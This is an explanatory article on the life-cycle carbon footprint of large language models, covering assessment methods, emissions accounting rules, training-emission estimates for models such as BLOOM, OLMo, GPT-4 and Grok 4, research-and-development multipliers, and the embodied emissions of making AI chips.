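# The life-cycle carbon footprint of large language models: training, use and the cost of short model lifetimes

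## What does a life-cycle assessment of a language model cover?

The life-cycle carbon footprint of a large language model is the total greenhouse gas emissions from developing the model, answering its users, and making and scrapping the machines used for both. Researchers express it in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming as the whole mix of gases. Development causes emissions before the model has any users, and answering them adds more for as long as the model stays in service. The footprint per answer includes a share of the development emissions, so it depends partly on how many answers the model gives before its provider replaces it.

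### Training and inference

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine what text it produces. Training sets these weights. Computers feed the model text cut into tokens, pieces often shorter than a word. The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right prediction more likely. Training repeats this step many times, with many pieces of text at a time. *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services* describes the training of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developers used more than 250 graphics processors (GPUs) at once. Such training typically takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

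Training produces a file of weights that can be copied and run without repeating the training, so training uses the same amount of electricity whether ten people use the model or a hundred million do. Running the trained model is called inference. A request is one prompt and its answer, and the computers must run the model again for each token of the answer. The electricity used for inference therefore grows with the number of requests and the length of the answers.

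The division between training and inference is less clear than it used to be. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), who argue in their paper *Position* for applying life-cycle assessment to machine learning, point out that developers now train in several stages and use auxiliary models to write training data. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, shift computing from training to inference. An assessor has to decide where to count each of these.

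### The four stages of an assessment

Life-cycle assessment (LCA) is a standardised method for adding up a product's environmental impacts from raw materials to disposal. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the principles in ISO 14040, *Environmental management — Life cycle assessment — Principles and framework* (2006), and the detailed requirements in ISO 14044. ISO 14040, which the Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *Environmental management* (2023) adopts word for word as a draft national standard, counts both services and software as products, so a language model qualifies as either. The method has four stages, and analysts go back and forth between them as data come in.

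The first stage, goal and scope, defines the study's purpose and what it will count. The central choice is the functional unit, the unit of service to which the study assigns impacts. In ISO 14040's example of drying hands, an analyst compares paper towels with an electric dryer by the amount of paper or hot air needed to dry the same number of pairs of hands. For a language model, the unit might be one request or 1,000 output tokens. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that a developer may prefer a set of trained models, and a user a batch of processed queries. The Stable Diffusion study used a year of the public service as its unit and arrived at 463 tonnes of CO2e, or about 3 grams for each of the 150 million images the service produced.

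The goal and scope also set the system boundary, which determines which processes count. The Stable Diffusion study included training, inference, web hosting, networks and users' own phones and computers. Devices and networks made up 45% of the carbon footprint. The total would have been about 255 tonnes if the boundary had covered only the data centre. The study left out the production of the training data because too little information was available. ISO 14040 allows omissions that would not significantly change the conclusions, but analysts are expected to state them. It is hard to know whether this omission made a difference, because the work of producing the data has not been measured.

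The inventory stage lists everything that crosses the boundary, such as electricity, materials and emissions. For a language model, this includes operational emissions from generating the electricity that runs and cools the computers, and embodied emissions from making, transporting and disposing of hardware and buildings. Many studies estimate the operational part instead of measuring it, by multiplying the hours of GPU use by the chip's thermal design power, a manufacturer's figure for its maximum draw. When the Stable Diffusion researchers reran a fraction of the training with an external power meter, the design-power estimate was 6% too high, while software that reads the chips' own sensors differed from the meter by about 25%. The researchers also found that the accuracy of the design-power estimate varied with the workload and the hardware, so its error could be larger in other cases.

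Impact assessment uses conversion factors to translate the inventory into environmental effects. A kilogram of methane, for instance, counts as nearly 30 kilograms of CO2 over a century. Climate change is one of several impact categories, so a study that reports only CO2e is a partial assessment. Results can differ between categories. In the Stable Diffusion study, users' devices and the networks accounted for more than 85% of the depletion of metals and minerals, about twice their share of the carbon emissions. According to ISO 14040, there is no scientific basis for merging the categories into a single score, because weighting them requires value judgements.

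In the last stage, interpretation, analysts identify the processes that contribute most to the result and test how much it depends on their assumptions. For example, the researchers arrived at 150 million images by counting 75 million visits to the site, assuming that half of them led to a request, and multiplying by the four images that each request returned. If every visit had led to a request, the number of images would have doubled and each image's share of the training footprint would have halved. These checks matter because, under ISO 14040, two studies are comparable only when their assumptions and context are equivalent. Published figures for language models often don't meet this condition. Fernandez and colleagues note that the energy figures of OpenAI and Google are difficult to compare because it is unclear what workloads they are based on.

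### From electricity to carbon

Operational emissions follow from a short multiplication:

emissions = energy of the computers × PUE × grid carbon intensity

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.1 means that cooling, power conversion and other overheads add 10% to the computing equipment's use. Grid carbon intensity is how many grams of CO2e a grid's power stations emit for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) they supply.

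Llama 4 Scout, a model that Meta released in 2025 for anyone to download, can serve as an example. Microsoft Azure's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, which carries Meta's description of the model, gives a training time of 5.0 million GPU-hours at 700 watts per GPU. That makes 3.5 million kWh. Suppose that the data centre had a PUE of 1.1 and the grid an intensity of 350 grams per kWh:

3.5 million kWh × 1.1 × 0.35 kg per kWh ≈ 1,350,000 kg, or 1,350 tonnes of CO2e

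Meta's own estimate is 1,354 tonnes, though the match is close in good part because of the round numbers chosen. The same run would have emitted about 2,200 tonnes in a data centre with a PUE of 1.8, and less than 200 tonnes with a PUE of 1.1 and a very clean grid (50 grams per kWh).

So the choice of these two multipliers can affect the estimate more than how carefully the energy was measured, and researchers often guess them. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of the literature on AI's environmental footprint, found that studies commonly assume a PUE between 1.5 and 1.8, regardless of which data centre was used. Other studies leave the factor out, which amounts to assuming a PUE of 1. Some authors use the average carbon intensity of the United States grid to avoid revealing where their data centres are.

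### Why one training run can have two carbon figures

Meta's second figure for the same Llama 4 Scout training run is zero. Both figures follow accepted rules. Most companies that report their emissions use the standards of the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol. These standards have required two calculations for purchased electricity since 2015, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026).

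The location-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the grid on which the company operates. The market-based method uses the company's electricity purchases. A company that buys contracts or certificates for wind or solar power may count the matching amount of electricity as zero-emission, even though its servers draw on the same mix of power as everyone else nearby. Training Scout and its sister model Maverick produced 1,999 tonnes of emissions by the location-based method and none by the market-based method. ConductAtlas' *Llama 4 Model Card* reproduces Meta's reasoning for the zero, which is that the company has matched all of its electricity use with clean and renewable energy.

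The 2015 rules do not require companies to match clean-power certificates to their electricity use hour by hour, so a data centre can run on gas power at night and count certificates for solar power generated at noon against it. In October 2025 the GHG Protocol proposed that large organisations match their certificates to their consumption in every hour, using clean power from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it. The proposal drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, and support for hourly matching was low, especially among companies and industry groups. Many respondents argued that the market-based method describes what a company buys and needs no physical link to what it uses. Others replied that a claim to clean power should correspond to the time and place of use, and some wanted to restrict such claims to newer clean-energy projects. In July 2026 the standard's governing board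 sent the market-based rules back for more work. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported that month that a second consultation would follow later in the year and the new standard in 2027.

The location-based figure is the useful one for assessing short model lifetimes. When the market-based figure is zero, emissions per request are also zero, so a model that its provider drops after three months looks no worse than one that serves for ten years. People who defend the present rules because they record purchases in effect concede that the result does not describe what a particular training run emitted. But the location-based figure usually relies on a grid average, and it gives a company no credit for clean power plants that its contracts helped to build. Neither figure includes emissions from making the GPUs, because both cover only purchased energy.

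### Spreading one-time emissions over years and uses

To calculate the footprint of a single request, an analyst has to amortise the emissions from making the hardware and those from training the model. Amortising a one-time emission means spreading it over the units of service that it makes possible.

Hardware lasts for years and serves many models, so the emissions from its manufacture are usually divided among them by time. Fernandez and colleagues assume that a GPU works for four years, so a job that occupies it for one year is assigned a quarter of those emissions. They describe the best way to attribute embodied emissions as an open research problem, but a chip's owner can at least plan and observe its years of service.

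Training emissions are harder to allocate, because the natural basis is the number of requests the model answers before it is retired. That number is not known until retirement, and outsiders can rarely obtain it even then. Fernandez and colleagues divide the emissions from training and the experiments before it by the model's total lifetime requests, and they urge developers to publish the data. The Stable Diffusion study counts training as part of production, alongside embodied emissions, and assigns the training emissions of all the model's versions to a single year of service.

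The Green Software Foundation, a consortium whose steering members include Google and Microsoft, uses two scores in its carbon standard for AI. *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* describes a provider score, which covers development and training, and a consumer score, which covers inference and monitoring. When the foundation set out to write the standard, it listed whether and how to include training among the "hard questions" on which its experts would have to agree. The Green AI Index, which the Green AI Institute released in 2024, instead uses emissions per training cycle as its unit.

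A short model lifetime affects the footprint differently under these conventions. If an analyst divides training emissions by the number of requests a model answers over its lifetime, retiring the model early raises the footprint of each request. If the provider and consumer have separate scores, the consumer's score does not change, and the emissions from frequent replacement appear only in the provider's score.

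### What AI studies mean by "life cycle"

In industrial ecology, a life cycle runs from mining the raw materials to scrapping the product. Authors writing about AI use the term much more loosely, some of them for training and inference alone. To find out how much of the life cycle the research covers, *From Cradle to Cloud* sorted 61 works from 2019 to 2025 into eight stages. A work could count towards several stages, but only towards those it analysed in substance.

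| Stage | What it includes | Works, out of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware manufacturing | Mining, chip fabrication, server assembly | 20 |
| Infrastructure | Data centre buildings, cooling, networks | 25 |
| Dataset creation | Collecting, filtering and generating training text | 5 |
| Experimentation | Trial runs before the final one | 8 |
| Training | The final training run, which produces the model | 31 |
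| Post-training adaptation | Fine-tuning, distillation, compression | 0 |
| Deployment and inference | Answering requests | 36 |
| End of life | Reuse, recycling and disposal of hardware | 8 |

Inference is now the most studied stage, whereas earlier work concentrated on training and often treated inference as negligible. Some of the counts overstate how thoroughly a stage is covered. For example, most of the 25 works on infrastructure deal with it only through an overhead factor such as PUE, which captures the electricity for cooling but not the concrete and steel. The zero for post-training adaptation understates coverage, because some studies include fine-tuning, the further training that fits a model to particular tasks, in a single figure for "training". Because few specify whether they do this, one training footprint may cover only the final run while another also covers everything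 that came after it.

In the few assessments that include the disposal of AI hardware, the end of life accounts for a few percent of the climate impact, so leaving it out has little effect on a carbon total. Leaving out experimentation matters more, because developers of large language models increasingly report that it takes at least as much computing as the final run. The review covers AI in general, and its sorting involved judgement, so a count of 20 or 25 is approximate, but that can't explain the gap between 36 works on inference and 5 on data.

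A standard meant to cover the whole life cycle may still divide it differently. Green Software Foundation's *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose* uses the five stages of a software project: inception, design and development, deployment, operation and monitoring, and end of life. None of these stages is hardware manufacturing, and "end of life" refers to decommissioning systems and handling their data.

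## How much carbon does training emit, and what counts as training?

Published estimates for training a single language model range from less than a tonne of CO2e, for a very small experimental model, to about 150,000 tonnes. Much of that range comes from differences in model size and local power supply, but some comes from what each estimate counts as training. Some estimates cover only the electricity the chips used during the final training run, which produces the released model. Others add idle servers, hardware manufacturing and months of earlier experiments.

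### From chip-hours to tonnes

Analysts usually start with GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran, and convert them to CO2e as in the Llama 4 Scout example.

That example assumed the chip ran at its full rated power the whole time. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) measured power draw more than once a second while training the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Their GPUs drew over 600 of a possible 700 watts during training, and just over 100 watts whenever the system paused to save a copy of the model. Rated power therefore overstates what the GPUs use, but the calculation understates the total by more because it leaves out the rest of the server, such as processors, memory and fans. For the institute's later Olmo 3 models, Morrison, Smith and Strubell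 multiplied the GPUs' energy by 1.74 to cover this other equipment, and then by PUE (*The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, 2026).

Outsiders often don't know the GPU-hours, but they may be able to estimate the total computation, meaning the number of arithmetic operations in the training. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, worked from a database of notable AI models that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. For models without published GPU-hours, they divided the total computation by what the chip can do at its peak. Chips do not sustain their peak, partly because they wait for data from one another. By comparing the two methods on 100 models with known GPU-hours, the researchers found that chips typically reached about 27% of it:

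GPU-hours = total operations ÷ (peak operations per GPU-hour × 0.27)

If a developer's chips really ran at 20% of their peak, this formula would understate the GPU-hours by about a quarter.

Morand and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, emitted roughly 15,000 tonnes of CO2e. They start from 57 million GPU-hours. At the chip's rated 400 watts, the GPUs alone would use 22,800 megawatt-hours (MWh). The rest of the servers brings the total to 27,400 MWh, and a PUE of 1.2 raises it to 32,800 MWh. On the average United States power mix, generating that electricity would emit about 12,200 tonnes of CO2e, and the hardware's embodied emissions make up the rest of the estimate. The researchers assumed the training took place in the United States because OpenAI is an American company. The same rule gave them 220 tonnes for BLOOM, an open-weight model, against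 published estimates of 50 to 80 tonnes, because it assumed the wrong location and power mix.

Location can change the result more than any other step. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), researchers at Amazon, in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, use 45,000 MWh as the training energy of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kWh, the calculation is:

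45 million kWh × 0.400 kg per kWh = 18 million kg, or 18,000 tonnes of CO2e

BLOOM's developers trained it in France, where nuclear power keeps the intensity at about 57 grams per kWh. The same run there would give:

45 million kWh × 0.057 kg per kWh ≈ 2.6 million kg, or 2,600 tonnes of CO2e

Two real models with almost the same number of weights, BLOOM and OpenAI's GPT-3, show the same effect. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) reports that GPT-3 took about three times as much electricity to train (1,287 MWh against 433 MWh) on a grid with 7.5 times the carbon intensity, so its training emitted over 20 times as much carbon. To compare models without this effect, *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first Llama models, applied the American average of 385 grams per kWh to all of them, including BLOOM. This makes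 the comparison of energy use fair, but the resulting figure for BLOOM is no longer what its training emitted. Bashir and colleagues recommend publishing energy and emissions side by side, which would let readers make either comparison.

### Disclosures and outside estimates

Most developers who publish training figures make open-weight models, and their figures are fairly small. Training the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 13B used 230 MWh and emitted 101 tonnes. Meta reported 420 tonnes for Llama 3.1 8B and a location-based figure of 1,354 tonnes for Llama 4 Scout. Morrison and colleagues (2025) noted that developers of proprietary models typically document neither energy use nor emissions. The large numbers in public debate are therefore almost all outside estimates. Using Epoch AI's data, Bashir and colleagues estimated that the energy used in final training runs ranged from under 500 MWh for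 BLOOM to over 200,000 MWh for the largest.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is at the top of that range. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, used 310,000 MWh and emitted 150,000 tonnes. That is 1,260 watts per chip, about what to expect from a GPU drawing 600 watts once the rest of the server and the cooling are included. The number of chip-hours is harder to check, because Epoch AI derived it from what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how much more training xAI had done.

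The Stanford AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, gives 72,816 tonnes for the same model, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate*. Epoch AI's figure is higher partly because it includes an allowance for the gas turbines at xAI's data centre, which emit about 1.3 times as much per kWh as the American grid. Without that allowance, it would still be about 117,000 tonnes, so the two estimates must also differ in the energy used or in what they count. Two serious estimates of one training run thus differ by a factor of two, and the five digits of the Stanford figure overstate its precision.

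For other proprietary models, the estimates are weaker still. Pachot and Petit (2026), in *Transparent Screening for LLM Inference and Training Impacts*, extrapolate from a few models with published emissions, guessing each model's size, training data and hardware. They estimate about 126,000 MWh for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 102,000 MWh for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 1,260 MWh for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hundredfold gap between competing models probably reflects the method more than the training runs. When the amount of training text is unknown, Pachot and Petit assume 20 tokens for each weight, so a model they assume is ten times larger also gets ten times the text and roughly a hundred times the estimated energy.

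The method can be tested on an open-weight model. Pachot and Petit estimate that training Llama 3.1 70B took 160 MWh, or about 60 tonnes on an average American grid. Meta reported seven times that for Llama 3.1 8B, a model in the same family with about a ninth as many weights. A likely reason is the assumption of 20 tokens per weight, which implies 1.4 trillion tokens for the 70B model, while Meta trained this generation on about 15 trillion. Pachot and Petit present their figures as orders of magnitude for screening, but the order of magnitude appears to be wrong in this case.

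| Model | Electricity (MWh) | CO2e (tonnes) | Kind of figure | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 230 | 101 | Disclosure | Morrison and colleagues (2025) |
| BLOOM | 433 | 25 | Disclosure | Luccioni and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 420 | Disclosure | Meta |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3,500 | 1,354 | Disclosure | Meta |
| GPT-4 | 32,800 | 15,000 | Outside estimate | Morand and colleagues |
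| GPT-5.2 | 102,000 | – | Outside estimate | Pachot and Petit |
| Grok 4 | 310,000 | 150,000 | Outside estimate | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | – | 72,816 | Outside estimate | Stanford AI Index |

The rows include different sources of emissions. For example, the GPT-4 figure includes hardware manufacturing, while the BLOOM figure covers only the GPUs' electricity.

### BLOOM step by step

BLOOM has unusually complete records, so it best shows how much a model's training footprint depends on what counts as training. More than a thousand researchers built it in a year-long project called BigScience. The final training run used 384 GPUs on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, for 118 days.

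| What the estimate includes | CO2e (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Electricity of the GPUs in the final run | 24.7 |
| The above, plus power for idle equipment | 39.3 |
| The above, plus a share of making the hardware | 50.5 |
| The whole project, including experiments and other models | 123.8 |

Luccioni and colleagues calculated the 24.7 tonnes by multiplying 1.08 million GPU-hours by each GPU's rated 400 watts and by the carbon intensity of the French grid. The figure covers what they call dynamic consumption, the power used to run the code.

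The researchers then measured how much power the computers draw when no code is running. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling needed 27 kilowatts. Turning the servers on without giving them any work added 64 kilowatts, and training BLOOM added another 109. Training therefore accounted for only 54.5% of the 200-kilowatt total. They used these shares to add 14.6 tonnes to the footprint.

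This step is approximate. The 14.6 tonnes cover only the idle servers, and treating the network, storage and cooling the same way would add about 6 tonnes. However, 200 kilowatts for 118 days comes to about 567 MWh, or 32 tonnes, which is less than the 39.3 tonnes in the table, probably because the GPUs drew less than their rated power.

Hardware manufacturing adds 11.2 tonnes. The last and largest step counts everything else that BigScience ran on the supercomputer. Training a trial model with 104 billion weights emitted 15.2 tonnes from dynamic consumption alone, and training one with about a billion weights emitted 9.1 tonnes. Evaluating the models accounted for 2.5 tonnes, and benchmarking, data processing and other tasks for 3.3 tonnes. Some of these smaller models were useful in their own right, and BigScience released several of them, so it is debatable whether all of their emissions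 should count towards BLOOM's footprint.

With idle power and hardware included, the final run accounts for 50.5 of the project's 123.8 tonnes, or 41%. The often-quoted 37% counts only dynamic consumption (the GPUs' electricity), which was 24.7 of 66.3 tonnes. Dividing 24.7 by 123.8 gives only 20%, but this compares the GPUs' electricity in the final run with a project total that includes idle power and hardware. By GPU-hours the share is 31%, because much of the earlier work used older chips that draw less power. *BLOOM* (2022), the project's paper on the model, gives the 37% as a share of "overall emissions" without naming the base, and Bashir and colleagues apply it to the 123.8 tonnes.

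### The R&D multiplier

The R&D multiplier is a whole project's computing divided by the computing used in its final training run. It was about three for BLOOM, and it varies widely among the few projects with good records.

| Project | Final runs' share | R&D multiplier | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 67% | 1.5 | Electricity |
| BLOOM | 31% | 3.2 | GPU-hours |
| Olmo 3 | 18% | 5.6 | GPU-hours |
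| Moshi | under 4% | over 25 | GPU-hours |
| Three large AI companies | 10–23% | 4–10 | Spending |

For the first OLMo assessment, Morrison and colleagues (2025) recorded 813 development runs, which used 459 MWh and emitted 159 tonnes. The final runs used 913 MWh and emitted 312 tonnes. Development therefore emitted about half as much as final training, or a third of the total. Later papers, including the one on Olmo 3, misstate this as about half of the total. The share also depends on the researchers' decision to count six unreleased models among the final runs. Counting them as development would raise development's share of emissions from 34% to 40%.

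By Olmo 3, development's share of GPU-hours had risen to 82%. Morrison and colleagues (2026) attribute the increase to the number of training stages, each with its own settings and data mixtures to test. Experiments made up 68.5% of the computing for the first and longest stage, and over 91% for each stage that trains the model to answer users. Including hardware and the production of training data, the project emitted about 4,250 tonnes, 647 of them from the final runs.

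That total is more than eight times the 493 tonnes of the earlier OLMo project, but the comparison exaggerates the growth because the earlier assessment left out the servers' other equipment. Applying the factor of 1.74 to the earlier figure as well would reduce the increase to about fivefold.

Moshi, a model for spoken conversation that the Paris laboratory Kyutai built in nine months, is the extreme case. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) draws on logs of 3,534 training runs that Kyutai provided. The whole project used about 5,000 MWh and emitted 319 tonnes. The final runs took less than 4% of the computing, while designing the model and tuning its settings took 71%. Another 11% went into safety analyses and ablation studies, in which researchers remove or change one part of a model to find out what it contributes. Most of that work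 came after the final model was ready.

Debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Kyutai discarded 1,472 runs because of bugs, poor settings or designs that did not work, but it stopped most of them early. Only 19 runs accounted for 30% of the computing. Reducing failures would therefore save less than one might expect from how common they are. López-Rauhut and colleagues recommend scaling down the largest experiments, especially ablation studies, and closely watching runs that use a lot of computing.

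Moshi's multiplier seems to be high mainly because it was a new kind of system. The final run of its text-only language model, a more familiar kind, took 15.5% of the computing, close to the figure for Olmo 3, while the main training stage of the new speech model took 3.9%. Kyutai was also a new laboratory, so its logs go back to the beginning. An established developer can reuse what it learned from earlier models, and the experiments behind that knowledge are not counted in the new model's footprint. Part of the difference between Moshi and OLMo therefore comes from where each project started.

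Evidence on frontier developers is scarcer. Morrison and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu of Epoch AI that final runs account for 10–23% of what three major AI companies spend on computing for research and development. This agrees well with the figure for Olmo 3, although the method is very different. But spending is only a rough guide to energy use, and a company's total includes work on models it never releases. Epoch AI describes the final run as the last step of a process in which experiments and dead ends use many times as much computing.

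The 18,000 tonnes in the earlier example would become 27,000 tonnes with a multiplier of 1.5, about 100,000 tonnes with 5.6, and 450,000 tonnes with 25. The highest figure is unlikely for a developer improving a familiar design. A figure near Olmo 3's is more plausible for a current model, but only the developer has the records to calculate it.

### Where training begins and ends

It was fairly clear which training run was BLOOM's final one. Developers now follow that kind of run with post-training, a series of shorter stages that turn a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions or reasons through problems. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* is the first detailed account of emissions from these stages.

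The Allen Institute released Olmo 3 in an "Instruct" version, which answers directly, and a "Think" version, which reasons at length first. Both start from the same base model. At the larger size, with 32 billion weights, the remaining training took 5.7 MWh for Instruct and 98.5 MWh for Think, about 17 times as much. Training the base model took 1,515 MWh, so the two versions differ much less in total training energy.

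Reinforcement learning causes most of the difference. In this method, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. The Think version's attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens, and writing them took 87% of the energy of its separate post-training. The GPUs that adjust the weights spent about three quarters of their time waiting and drew only 130–220 watts, so an estimate based on their rated 700 watts would be several times too high.

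When a model writes attempts during training, it uses the same process as when it answers users. An assessor who measures a data centre's inference without checking its purpose could therefore count this electricity as use. The same applies to synthetic training data, which is text that existing models write for new ones to learn from. Producing it for Olmo 3 emitted an estimated 675 tonnes, slightly more than all the final runs together. Whether these emissions count as training is a matter of definition, but an assessment that covered only the synthetic data and the final runs would roughly halve its total by leaving the data out.

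The end of training is just as unclear. Providers often keep adjusting a model after its release, for example to make it safer or to update its knowledge. Bashir and colleagues describe two ways to account for these updates. A provider can count each update as a new model with its own emissions and users, which is simple but makes the footprint per request jump with every update. Or it can add the update's emissions to those of the original model and recalculate the footprint for the remaining requests, which gives a smoother figure but requires a running account over the model's whole life. There is no standard for choosing between them. Databases are also inconsistent, since 30 of the 234 models that Morand and colleagues examined are adaptations of earlier models, and the figures for these cover only the adaptation.

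### Three tiers for reporting

For many physical products, industries have agreed on product category rules, which specify the life-cycle stages that every assessment must include. No such rules exist for training AI models. Bashir and colleagues think it is too early for a full set of rules, and propose three tiers that separate what developers can report today from what needs better data or common rules.

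| | Tier 1: possible now | Tier 2: needs more data | Tier 3: needs agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | The final training run | Experiments and data processing as well | How to share a base model's emissions among those who build on it |
| Power | All equipment during the final run, including idle power and cooling | All equipment during every activity | How to divide the power of computers that several users share |
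| Hardware | Embodied emissions from public estimates | Embodied emissions from the operator's own data | Common rules for calculating embodied emissions |
| Location | Yearly average of the local grid | Grid intensity hour by hour | Which kind of emission factor to use |

The last cell includes the dispute over location-based and market-based figures, and the choice between a grid's average and marginal carbon intensity. Marginal intensity reflects the power stations that respond to additional demand.

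Tier 1 would clearly improve on most current disclosures, since it covers idle equipment and hardware. For BLOOM, it corresponds roughly to the 50.5 tonnes. But it covers only the final run, so it would include less than a fifth of Olmo 3's emissions and less than 13 of Moshi's 319 tonnes. Bashir and colleagues themselves note that life-cycle standards typically let analysts omit only processes below about 1% of energy or mass, and that research and development is far above this threshold.

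They propose requiring developers to document what they leave out and estimate its size. Doing that well would take most of the records that Tier 2 calls for. Morrison and colleagues (2026) see less reason to wait. They argue that their work on Olmo 3 shows detailed accounting is feasible, and that every developer should at least publish a multiplier alongside the figure for the final run. This seems a reasonable minimum, because a company that schedules its own GPUs can add up the hours without an industry standard.

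### Has training's footprint stopped growing?

Research on the subject began in 2019, when Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated the emissions of several language models. They distinguished a single training run from the tuning and research around it. Their best-known figure, 284 tonnes, was for an automated search for a better model design. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues at Google, where the search had taken place, put its actual emissions at about 3.2 tonnes. The earlier estimate had assumed that the search used full-size models and ordinary data centres, whereas Google had tested small models on more efficient equipment. Other outside estimates, including those for today's proprietary models, may also rest on wrong assumptions.

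In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson and colleagues argued that better algorithms, chips and data centres, together with cleaner electricity, could reduce emissions faster than demand for training increased them. Their forecast extended to 2030 and depended on the whole field adopting these practices.

Morand and colleagues found no sign of the plateau in models from 2013 to 2025. The energy use and carbon footprint of training a notable model both grew exponentially over the period, even though the chips' computing per watt also improved exponentially. Models trained on the most efficient chips also tended to use the most energy, because developers used those chips to train larger models. Morand and colleagues consider this consistent with a rebound effect, in which efficiency gains encourage more use.

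They also used a simulation to test whether cleaner power could have reversed the trend. Even when they cut the carbon intensity of each model's electricity by 25% a year from 2019, to less than a fifth of its actual level by 2025, the footprint of new models still rose.

Average training emissions rose from 487 tonnes per model in 2015–2016 to 2,020 tonnes in 2020–2022, according to Orange's *Keeping watch on the carbon footprint of machine learning*, an interview with Sasha Luccioni. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year as of 2025, while the energy efficiency of AI hardware improved by about 40% a year.

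The data rule out a plateau in training footprints among notable models up to 2025, but what will happen by 2030 remains unsettled. Morand and colleagues estimated the footprints of individual models that Epoch AI considers notable, whereas Patterson and colleagues were concerned with the emissions of the whole field. Morand and colleagues' estimates use national power mixes, so they don't account for developers who choose unusually clean or dirty sites. A model's release date explains only about a third of the variation in its training footprint, and small models continue to appear. The data may also understate the growth because they leave out development runs, which grew much faster than the final runs between the two OLMo assessments.

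## How much do chips and data centres add?

Embodied emissions make up roughly a tenth of AI hardware's lifetime emissions on a grid of average carbon intensity, and can reach about half on a very clean grid. Published estimates of this share vary even more widely, because analysts count different equipment and have to guess how long it will last.

### Measuring what it takes to make a chip

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train and run models. Most are GPUs, and each sits on a card with memory, voltage regulators, a circuit board and a heatsink. For a long time, manufacturers published no data on the emissions from making these cards, so researchers used figures for other computers. The BLOOM assessment, for example, assumed 150 kilograms of CO2e per GPU.

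Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025), in *More than Carbon*, checked that guess by taking a card apart. Cloud providers gave them broken Nvidia A100s, the most widely used GPU for AI training from 2020 until late 2023. The emissions from making a chip depend on its area, so the researchers dissolved the packaging of the larger chips in hot sulphuric acid and measured the silicon inside with a caliper. They also ground up the components, burned off the plastics and dissolved the rest in acid to measure the amount of each metal. They matched these quantities to databases of manufacturing processes. The emissions from making one card came to 127.6 kilograms, or 141 kilograms with transport and disposal. The chip and its memory caused 82% of the manufacturing emissions.

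The result supports the earlier guess, but a teardown doesn't measure the factory's emissions. The figure for emissions per square centimetre of silicon came from a database, and using a different database changed the result for the chip and memory by about 50%.

Nvidia, which can use data from its own suppliers, reports 1,312 kilograms for a board with eight H100s (the A100's successor), or 164 kilograms per card. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimate 225 kilograms for the same card from its chip area and memory capacity. The totals are fairly close, but the breakdowns differ widely. Morand and colleagues attribute 176 kilograms to memory, against Nvidia's 68, and only 16 kilograms to the GPU chip, against Nvidia's 42. They assume that memory takes up as much silicon per gigabyte as it did years ago, which probably explains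 some of the gap.

The most detailed factory data come from Google. In *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025) assessed five of the company's accelerators, called TPUs, using confidential details such as how many chips a factory discards. Making and transporting one TPU emitted between 208 and 585 kilograms. Including a share of the host computer and the data centre building raised the range to between 386 and 1,101 kilograms.

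Morand and colleagues estimate that the carbon emitted in making one card rose from about 50 to about 200 kilograms between 2013 and 2025, mainly because of added memory. But newer cards also do far more computation. Between Google's 2020 and 2024 chips for general use, embodied emissions rose by 79% per chip but fell by two thirds per computation.

### Assigning a share to one training run

To charge a training run for the hardware, analysts work out how much of the hardware's life it used up:

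embodied emissions of a run = (GPU-hours used ÷ working hours in a GPU's life) × emissions of making one GPU

Falk and colleagues assume that an A100 works around the clock for three years, or 26,280 hours. Dividing 141 kilograms by that gives 5.4 grams per GPU-hour. For GPT-4, they use the same unofficial figure of 57 million GPU-hours as the estimate of its training emissions described earlier:

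57 million hours × 5.4 g per hour ≈ 308 million g, or 308 tonnes of CO2e

Chips and data centres add about 3% of the estimated total for training GPT-4 in Iowa, and electricity accounts for the other 97%. For BLOOM, which ran on cleaner French power, electricity's share is 87%.

The formula spreads a GPU's embodied emissions over only the hours it is in use, so a GPU used half the time has twice the embodied emissions per working hour of one in constant use. Constant use is a fair assumption for a cluster reserved for training, but GPUs that serve users are idle when there are no requests. Falk and colleagues therefore expect manufacture to matter more for inference than for training.

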